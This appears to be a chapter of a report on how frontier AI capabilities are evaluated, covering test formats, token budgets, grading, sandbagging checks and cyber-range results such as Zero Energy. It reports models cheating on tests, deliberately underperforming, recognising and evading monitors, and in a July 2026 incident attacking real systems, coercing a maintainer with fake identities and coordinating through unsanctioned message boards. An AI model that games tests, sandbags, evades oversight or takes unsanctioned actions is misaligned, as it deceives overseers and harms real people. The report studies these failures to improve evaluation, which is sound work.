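Once testers have access to a model, they decide which version to run, what kind of test to use, how much effort and computing power to spend, how many times to repeat each task and how to mark the results. Each of these decisions affects the score, so changing one between editions can look like a change in the models.

### Models and versions

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general-purpose ability. For the Trends Report, it also looked for models that people were likely to use in high-stakes work, and added open models where they helped show how far capabilities had spread. This selection suits charts of the best score so far, but it can't support claims about the typical AI product, because a cheap and widely used model may never come near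 the frontier.

Versions of a model that share a name can differ in their updates and safeguards, so a useful test record gives the exact version, the date, the active safeguards, the tools and the computing budget. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an August 2026 account of a test that went wrong, the Institute switches off developers' misuse filters in its cyber tests to see a model's underlying ability. Otherwise a model that refused a task would score the same as one that couldn't do it. Scores obtained without these filters may overstate the help an ordinary customer could get.

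Testers may also have to leave a model out of part of their work if they have only partial access to it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) omits GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of how models reason about cheating, because the testers could not see those models' full reasoning.

### The six test formats

AISI uses six formats, which answer different questions. The costs below are relative, and follow from the labour and equipment that each format needs.

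| Format | What it can show | What it cannot show | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-graded task sets | What a model knows, or can solve in an exercise with a checkable answer | Whether a person could put the answer to use | Lowest: software runs and marks the tasks |
| Long-form tasks | Whether written instructions contain the essential steps | Whether a beginner could follow them | Low to medium: specialists write the marking guide and check samples |
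| Agent tasks | Whether a model can plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over many steps | Whether it would succeed against real systems and real obstacles | Medium to high: long runs in a secure simulated environment |
| Expert red-teaming | That a weakness exists, and how long specialists took to find it | That no other weakness exists | High: specialists' time for every model |
| Uplift studies | How much AI help changes what people achieve | How much a later model would help | Very high: participants, supervision and sometimes a laboratory |
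| Human-impact studies | How AI use affects people's beliefs, feelings or behaviour | Effects that take longer to appear than the study lasts | High to very high: large samples and comparison groups |

Tests that are quick to run suit a recurring report because testers can apply them to every new model. AISI's private chemistry and biology sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions, which a team can run again as soon as it gets access to a new model. A study with human participants takes much longer, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

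Producers can use the expensive formats to check the cheap ones. For example, the AI Security Institute scored many model-written laboratory protocols on paper and then tried a selection in a laboratory. If the paper scores predict which protocols work in the laboratory, producers can use those scores alone for models released between laboratory checks. They need to repeat the check, though, because a later model might write protocols that fail for reasons the marking guide doesn't cover.

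### Elicitation and computing budgets

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. To measure its effect, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model. The team changed the model's standing instructions, its tool for running commands and the structure that helped it handle long tasks. The model's cyber score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The underlying model stayed the same, and it could process up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

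The Institute also compared its best scaffold with one it had not optimised. The best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate, so the same token budget would allow nearly eight times as many attempts.

These gains may not carry over fully to other tasks. In the main text, the Institute describes the 10-point gain as an improvement on its development set, which normally means the tasks engineers use while making changes. In the chart caption, however, it describes a result on its cyber task set and says it developed the scaffold on separate tasks. If the team measured the gain on the tasks it used for tuning, part of it may come from fitting the scaffold to those tasks. Producers can avoid this doubt by tuning on one set of tasks and reporting scores only from another.

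The computing budget can matter even more than the scaffold. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the team raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate *S* rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget *B*:

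*S*(*B*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *B*

Here *a* is a constant and *b* is the gain from each doubling of the budget. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That budget increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. However, testing at the budget with the lowest cost per success will miss tasks that a well-funded attacker would pay more to solve. With its 50-million-token limit, AISI paid around $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At that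 average, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 per model.

AISI's follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. The number of tokens grows roughly as *h*^α, where *h* is the human time and α is between 0.7 and 1.0. An agent spends thousands of tokens on something a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed one simulated cyber-attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

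Readers should treat a reported score as a lower bound because someone with a better scaffold or more money might get more from the same model. How far the score falls short varies by subject. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine, because cheating, leaked answers or a lenient marker can push it above what the model can do.

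Changing the set-up between editions can create a trend that has little to do with the models. Suppose a model scores 40% in one edition and its successor scores 55% in the next, after the testers have improved the scaffold. If the new scaffold added ten points, as in AISI's experiment, only five of the 15 points came from the new model. Changing the token limit can have a similar effect. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year also became about 60% steeper.

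Keeping the old set-up forever would hide progress, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. It is better to run several models with both the old and new set-ups, publish the difference, and recalculate earlier scores where the older models are still available. AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets, so readers can compare models at the same budget and see whether their scores are still rising when the test stops.

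### Repeated attempts

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The Trends Report's usual ten attempts per task (20 for questions that included laboratory images) give a fair picture of a task that a model solves about half the time, but they can easily miss a rare success. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

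With a 5% success rate and ten attempts, the chance is about 40%, so testers would more often than not record a zero.

The formula also shows why a report must state how it defines success. The same model would score 5% if the report averages over single attempts and 40% if it counts at least one success in ten attempts. The average suits a user who needs the model to work reliably, but the second figure may be more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

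Testers don't need the same number of attempts on every task. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of money on tasks that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A producer who adopts it should still set the stopping rule in advance, because stopping when a result looks good would bias the score.

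### Grading and transcript review

Software can mark a capture-the-flag task by checking whether the model found the right text. AISI often uses language models to judge open-ended answers. Two models grade laboratory protocols on a scale from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component.

Model judges make it affordable to mark thousands of answers, but they can make the same mistake every time. If a judge gives higher marks to long or confident answers, running the test again won't remove the error. Testers can look for such errors by asking qualified people to mark a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's scores, then measuring how often and in which direction the marks differ. The AI Security Institute has published a statistical framework for assessing judges' reliability during the main analysis. The institute's laboratory trials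 of selected protocols are stronger evidence than agreement between human markers and model judges, because both could approve a procedure that doesn't work.

Replacing the judge between editions can shift scores, just as changing the scaffold can. A change of judge is easier to correct for, because testers can keep the old answers and mark them again.

Even with accurate marking, a score can mislead if a model cheated to reach the answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs with a language-model tool and found that models cheated either by obtaining existing solutions or by exploiting the way the test scored them. AISI used its own monitor to measure how often models tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1%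 (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

These figures include failed attempts to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published result. It improved the automated monitor in several rounds to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. Asking the models would have been less reliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Cheating can undermine a whole test, and AISI reports that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

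Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found quality problems including refusals and faulty tools. A model may score zero because a tool didn't work, so testers need to read failed attempts as well as successful ones before drawing conclusions about capability.

### Contamination and saturation

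Public benchmarks can be contaminated, and SWE-bench Verified shows signs of this. Developers can also focus on public benchmarks without training on the answers. In the Trends Report, open models trailed closed ones by only four months on a collection of mainstream benchmarks but by eight months on METR's longer tasks. AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may optimise more heavily for the mainstream tests, which may help explain the difference, though open models may also be worse at long tasks.

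Private questions reduce both problems but do not remove them. A model with internet access may find a published solution during the test. Testers who use a developer's interface send their questions to the developer's servers, so they need terms that stop the developer from storing the questions or training on them. The best protection is a supply of unused tasks of similar difficulty. If a model does much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

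Saturation happens when the best models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes them. A flat line near 100% then reflects the limit of the test, and the models may still be improving. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI warned that simulated networks without defences would stop distinguishing the most capable models. Adding active defenders would make the test harder and more realistic, since no one responds in the existing networks when a model sets off an alert.

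To replace a saturated test without breaking the series, testers need a period of overlap in which they run the old and new tests on the same models, while the old one still separates some of them. AISI used this design in July 2026, when it ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one. Results from the overlap can show whether the two tests rank models in the same order and how their scores relate. If the relationship is weak, the producer should start a new line on the chart, because the tests are probably measuring different abilities.

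Reports can also use human working time to compare results from an old test with those from a new one, if experts estimate it the same way for both. A score of 30% on day-long tasks may represent more progress than 95% on one-hour tasks, which readers could not tell from the percentages alone.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would make a dangerous model look safe. In experiments by the AI Security Institute (AISI), even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could underperform subtly when instructed to. AISI also used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no model openly reasoning about intending to underperform. In a few cases, models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

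If the monitor had caught every case and the transcripts were independent, finding none in 2,700 would put the true rate below about 3/2,700, or 0.11%, with 95% confidence. If it caught only a tenth of cases, the limit would rise to 1.1%. The real detection rate is hard to know because the monitor looked for intentions that models wrote down. In AISI's later work on cheating, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, which makes this limitation more serious. The 2,700 transcripts are therefore good evidence against open, frequent sandbagging in models up to 2025, but much weaker evidence against sandbagging that models don't mention in their reasoning.

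AISI has also tried probes, small classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read the models' text became less accurate on harder tasks. On a larger model doing a complex task with tools, both methods became less accurate. Models make more honest mistakes on harder tasks, and monitors can misclassify these as deliberate failures.

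Evaluation awareness affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. A model that recognises a test of its skill still has to solve the task, so its success remains good evidence of ability. In a test of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys limits when no one seems to be watching, recognising the test can change the result completely.

Developers' 2026 system cards show that the problem is growing. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers look for both evaluation awareness and sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, so OpenAI's finding weakens both checks.

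Making tests more realistic can help, but testers may overlook clues in their own systems. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had identified the Institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite initial countermeasures. Testers and developers can also disagree about why a model behaved well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

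A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's evaluations, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that reconstructed the situation. In them, the model frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results.

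Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. This seems right for monitoring reports, because an evaluator who dismissed every such case would discard evidence of the kind of reasoning that preceded the real attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic likewise attributed the incidents of that summer partly to "motivated reasoning", which it had described in earlier system cards.

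### Containing the tests

The attack happened during the comparison of old and new cyber ranges. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour the team had stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

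AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was normal in its cyber tests, so they had not broken out of their isolated environment. It had not told them to keep their activity within the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve as intended. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also acted this way when their instructions were correct. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it soon enough as capabilities improved.

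The incident also meant that some runs were no longer independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used material it had left behind. A success in one run could therefore depend partly on another, and counting these runs as separate attempts would make the results look more certain than they were.

OpenAI had a larger failure of the same kind that month, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

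Checking after the event is slow and can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models reached real systems because of a misconfigured test. Anthropic had found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan missed a set containing the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

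AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. By 1 October, it had resumed most evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Teams must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in cyber testing. They also do more to check that a task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route. AISI (2026) wrote in its October follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

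Anthropic has also changed its containment and monitoring, and developed practices for outside evaluators. These improvements create another break in a monitoring report's series of scores. A model with restricted internet access may score lower than it would have under the old rules, and closer monitoring may stop runs that would previously have continued. AISI will need to rerun some earlier models under the new conditions before it can compare new cyber scores with those from before the incident.

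## Measuring cyber-offence and vulnerability discovery

Cyber-offence ranges from knowing how a common software flaw works to taking over a company's network without help. Testers measure it with knowledge questions, exercises on a single vulnerability, capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and searches for unknown flaws in real software. Each type of test is more realistic than the one before it and usually costs more to build. The strongest models of 2026 reached the top of the scale on several of these tests, so readers need to know which kind of task produced a high score.

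### From exam questions to real software

Knowledge questions are the cheapest measure. Testers ask a model about security, usually with a choice of answers, and software marks the result. A correct answer means that the model can recognise a true statement, which is a long way from being able to act on it. Guessing also raises the score. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from *m* options, its expected score is

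*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

A model that scores 40% on questions with four options may therefore know only 20% of the answers.

In a single-vulnerability exercise, testers give the model a program with a flaw and ask it to find the flaw or show that an attacker could use it. Success demonstrates a practical skill, but the testers have already done part of an attacker's work by picking a program they know is vulnerable. The flaws often come from public records, so the model may have seen them in training.

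This problem may explain a large gap in GPT-6 Astra's scores. OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on software vulnerabilities. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. But the recent vulnerabilities may be harder. Testers could check this by running an older model, whose training ended before either set became public, on both sets. If that model also did worse on the recent vulnerabilities, difficulty would explain at least part of the gap.

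Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to mark, but every task has a guaranteed solution, and the system contains little besides what the model needs to find it. The model is also usually not penalised for noisy activity that defenders could detect. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the Institute said that the limitations of these tasks had inspired its move to cyber ranges.

A range requires a model to use its skills in sequence across a whole network, so a modest improvement in reliability can turn a range from mostly unsolved to mostly solved. If a model succeeds at each of *n* steps with probability *p*, independently and without retries, it completes the attack with probability *p*^*n*. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at 96% of steps would finish it about 27% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98.5% would finish it about 62% of the time.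 Agents can often go back and try again, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Testers can also give partial credit for the stages a model completes. This is more informative than scoring every incomplete attempt as zero, but readers need to know how each stage was scored. In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute charted success on the first three of a range's nine flags, with each flag attempted in isolation. If the stages were independent, a model that captured each of three flags half the time in isolation would capture all three in a row only about one time in eight.

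Searching for unknown flaws in real software is the most realistic of these measures because nobody planted the flaws. The model succeeds if it finds one that the maintainers did not know about. But testers can't tell how many flaws the model missed, because there is no complete list to check against, and finding a flaw in one product is only part of an attack on an organisation. Testers also need permission to probe real systems. In July 2026, AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform.

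*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that evaluations in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. It concerns defensive work, but the warning applies equally to attacks.

### The Institute's difficulty levels

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. The glossary of the Trends Report defines four levels.

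| Level | Experience | Examples the Institute gives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, but some technical expertise | Data analysts, engineers |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years of professional experience | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years, or a specialism in one part of the field | Ransomware developers, analysts in a security operations centre |
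| Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of several areas | Veterans in the field |

The scale makes scores easier for outsiders to understand, but each label describes a task, so a model that completes an expert-level task may lack much of what an expert knows. The levels also cover unequal spans of experience, two years for an apprentice and seven for a practitioner, so moving up one level does not always represent the same amount of progress.

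The inconsistent definition of an apprentice matters most in the report's headline that models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. The AI Security Institute's executive summary defines apprentice tasks as needing under one year of experience and expert tasks as needing at least ten, a rise of more than nine years and more than tenfold. The glossary defines an apprentice as having one to three years of experience, so the rise could be as little as seven years, or about 3.3-fold. A reader who combines the two definitions could also think models had climbed almost three levels instead of the headline's two, because someone with six months' experience falls short of the glossary's apprentice level.

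The headline also leaves out how often the models succeeded. In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time, and the 2025 expert-level milestone required a model to complete only one expert-level task. The headline therefore compares early successes at two levels, and does not mean that models had mastered apprentice-level tasks before they completed an expert-level one. A producer can prevent this misunderstanding by giving a success rate for each level.

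### Results up to mid-2026

Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to just over 10% in early 2024, and the best models averaged 50% in 2025. That year, the AI Security Institute tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. Models did much worse on the range with nine flags. They increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags, but success rates on the second and third remained low. The Institute concluded that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages.

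That conclusion was out of date within months. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved further on capture-the-flag tasks and significantly on multi-step attacks. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete an AISI range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this to mean that the gains were not limited to one model family.

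In the same round of tests, success rates on expert-level tasks were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news. A year earlier, completing even one such task had been a milestone. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank them with confidence.

The range results are even less precise. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. For GPT-5.5, gentic.news gives 2 of 10, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news article on a later round of tests, gives 3 of 10. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different rounds, or one may be wrong, but a difference of one attempt in ten would not change how the models compare.

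According to the same article, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. The difference could be due to chance, since two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more runs out of ten about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

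These results also concern the most capable closed models. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the Institute published the first results from its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route.

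The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives details from the technical report. To make the range a credible target, the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on individual machines. During the design, specialists also carried out threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might approach a system and which defences they would face.

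When testers don't plant a route, success is more impressive but failure is harder to interpret. The model may have been too weak, or the network may have had no weakness within the model's reach. With a planted route, testers know that a solution exists, so a model that fails has missed something. Once any model solves a range without a planted route, testers know that it can be solved and can interpret other models' failures with more confidence.

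The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials for it. They had no internet access, which the Institute had restricted after the July incident. The Institute gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. A run counted as solved if the model recovered stored password data for that section's main administrator account.

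GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run. Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model's actions. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's score from 100% to 92%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though the Institute cautions that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

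The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The last column gives the true success rates consistent with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the runs were independent.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Consistent success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 3% to 56%, or 7% to 65% |
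| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Depends on the number of runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The 12 runs count as independent evidence only if agents in one run could not affect another. This needs checking because agents in the July incident had used material left by earlier runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Given the fastest and median times, the runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, more than the 96 hours in four days, so some overlapped.

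#### Time and cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model therefore solved the range in a little over a third of the time and at about 40% of the cost. Headlines used the figures from the fastest of its 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

Running time, cost and token counts become more important when models succeed on every run, because success rates then no longer distinguish the models. Running time depends partly on how quickly the developer's computers respond, and cost depends on the prices the developer sets. Token counts avoid both problems, although models can divide the same text into tokens differently.

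Measured success also depends on the computing budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, more than the limit of 50 million in AISI's March study of computing budgets. Under that limit, at least half of the successful runs would probably have ended early and counted as failures.

Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months the Institute had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A useful human comparison would give experienced attackers the same starting point and goal, and measure how often they succeeded and how long they took.

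#### What limits the result

The most serious problem was a mistake in the network's configuration. Zorz explains that it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The Institute said the models had effectively started from assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they could have entered this one from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

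The network had automated security software but no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. A competent team would have plenty of time to notice a model that takes 15 hours, if the model's actions triggered alerts that someone read. The test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage.

Other conditions made the task easier. The Institute switched off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well with the range's layers of virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, though many real organisations are also slow to install updates. As in its other cyber tests, the Institute had disabled the models' safeguards.

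The small size of the network could have helped the models by giving them less to search, or hindered them because it had fewer of the weaknesses that build up in a working organisation. It had no cloud services, real users or old systems left in place for convenience. The Institute acknowledges that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today.

The Institute described its results as a lower bound. The models could have done better with better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human directing the agent. The Institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may matter more for misuse than what they can do alone.

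The Institute was most impressed that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This behaviour makes it less likely that the models solved the range by recalling a known solution, but readers have to trust the Institute's reading of transcripts that it cannot safely publish.

The configuration mistake weakens the result, but if all three models had the same advantage, it does not explain why the two Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Zero Energy is strong evidence that the newest models can take over a small, carefully secured network when they start with access to its internal systems and nobody responds to the attack. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models at its highest cyber threshold. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability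 demands a response* (2026) treats the progress as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks.

The range may soon stop being useful for ranking frontier models. Henry de Zoete, who heads the Institute, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The Institute plans to test other developers' models on the range, which will at least give the first comparison between companies.

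### Public benchmarks and PACEbench

Outsiders can check the public benchmarks in Concordia AI's reports more easily than AISI's private ranges. But public cyber benchmarks tend to consist of questions and self-contained exercises, because whole networks are hard to package and maintain for other testers.

Concordia AI's first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, is now mainly useful as a record of how models performed on public tests before any had completed The Last Ones. The cyber risk index in the 2026 reports is harder to interpret, because it can rise when models become better at attacks or when they refuse fewer harmful requests, and because the platform changed in July. For cyber capability alone, scores on the same benchmark, run in the same way, are a better starting point than the index.

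Public tests remain useful for models behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, for example, trailed the best models in Concordia AI's November comparison, which included GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, so both models would probably have scored zero on it, hiding the difference between them. A monitoring report that covers many developers therefore needs easy tests as well as hard ones.

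Shanghai AI Laboratory's PACEbench, released in October 2025, falls between single exercises and full ranges. It places real vulnerabilities in four settings:

- one vulnerable machine;
- a mixture of vulnerable and sound machines;
- a chain in which the model has to get through one machine to reach the next;
- a vulnerable machine protected by defensive software.

This design helps testers see why a model failed. If it succeeds on a single machine but not in the mixture, it may have trouble choosing a target. If it fails only on the chain, it more likely has trouble planning or carrying information from one step to the next. In the original tests, all seven models struggled with the more complex settings and none got past the defences.

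Those results are also from 2025. The paper *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of cyber ranges, reports that frontier systems can make progress through networks resembling a company's and get past defences on individual machines. The two benchmarks use different tasks and defences, so comparing their results does not show how much models improved in between. Testers could measure that by running the 2026 models on PACEbench.

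Open ranges also let other teams check a test's design for errors. Outsiders may not notice a mistake such as the Zero Energy misconfiguration if the range is private.

### Counting vulnerabilities

The number of vulnerabilities a model is reported to have found depends on what the testers count. A model may list many suspected flaws, and people or software then have to check which are real, new and dangerous.

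| What testers count | What they need to establish | What the number still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The model reported a possible flaw | Whether the flaw exists |
| Confirmed flaws | Someone, or an automated check, reproduced the flaw | Whether it matters for security, or was already known |
| New flaws | Neither the maintainers nor public records had it | How much harm it could cause |
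| Severe flaws | Qualified reviewers rated the likely harm by a stated scale | Whether an attacker could use it in practice |
| Exploitable flaws | A controlled demonstration worked under realistic settings | How many organisations are exposed |
| Patched flaws | The maintainers accepted the report and released a fix | Whether users installed the fix |

These categories do not form a strict sequence. For instance, maintainers may patch a flaw that nobody has shown to be exploitable, and a severe flaw may already be known. Testers also need to remove duplicates, because a model can describe one underlying mistake in several reports.

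The choice of category can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose Model A reports 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which reviewers confirm 100. After they remove duplicates and known flaws, 40 remain, and four of these are severe and exploitable. Model B reports 80 candidates, of which reviewers confirm 60. Thirty are distinct and new, and 12 of these are severe and exploitable. Model A leads by more than twelve to one on candidates, but Model B finds three times as many severe, exploitable flaws. Reviewers also waste far less time on Model B's candidates, since 75% are real, compared with 10% of Model A's.

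The widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and ratings of 9 or above count as critical. The basic score describes the flaw itself and gives little indication of how many people use the affected software. A critical flaw in an abandoned program may put fewer people at risk than a moderate one in a popular database. If the model rates its own findings, human reviewers should check a random sample before a report uses the ratings.

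Even a careful count cannot reveal how many flaws a model missed. In a test with known flaws, testers can calculate the share it found. In real software, the overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate. If the first search finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab* / *c*

If one model finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two language models probably find many of the same flaws, which enlarges the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

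*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows why the number alone is a poor measure. It reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Zero-days are flaws that have no fix because the maintainers do not yet know about them. These affected widely used software and mobile devices, and included a memory-corruption flaw in a widely deployed database system.

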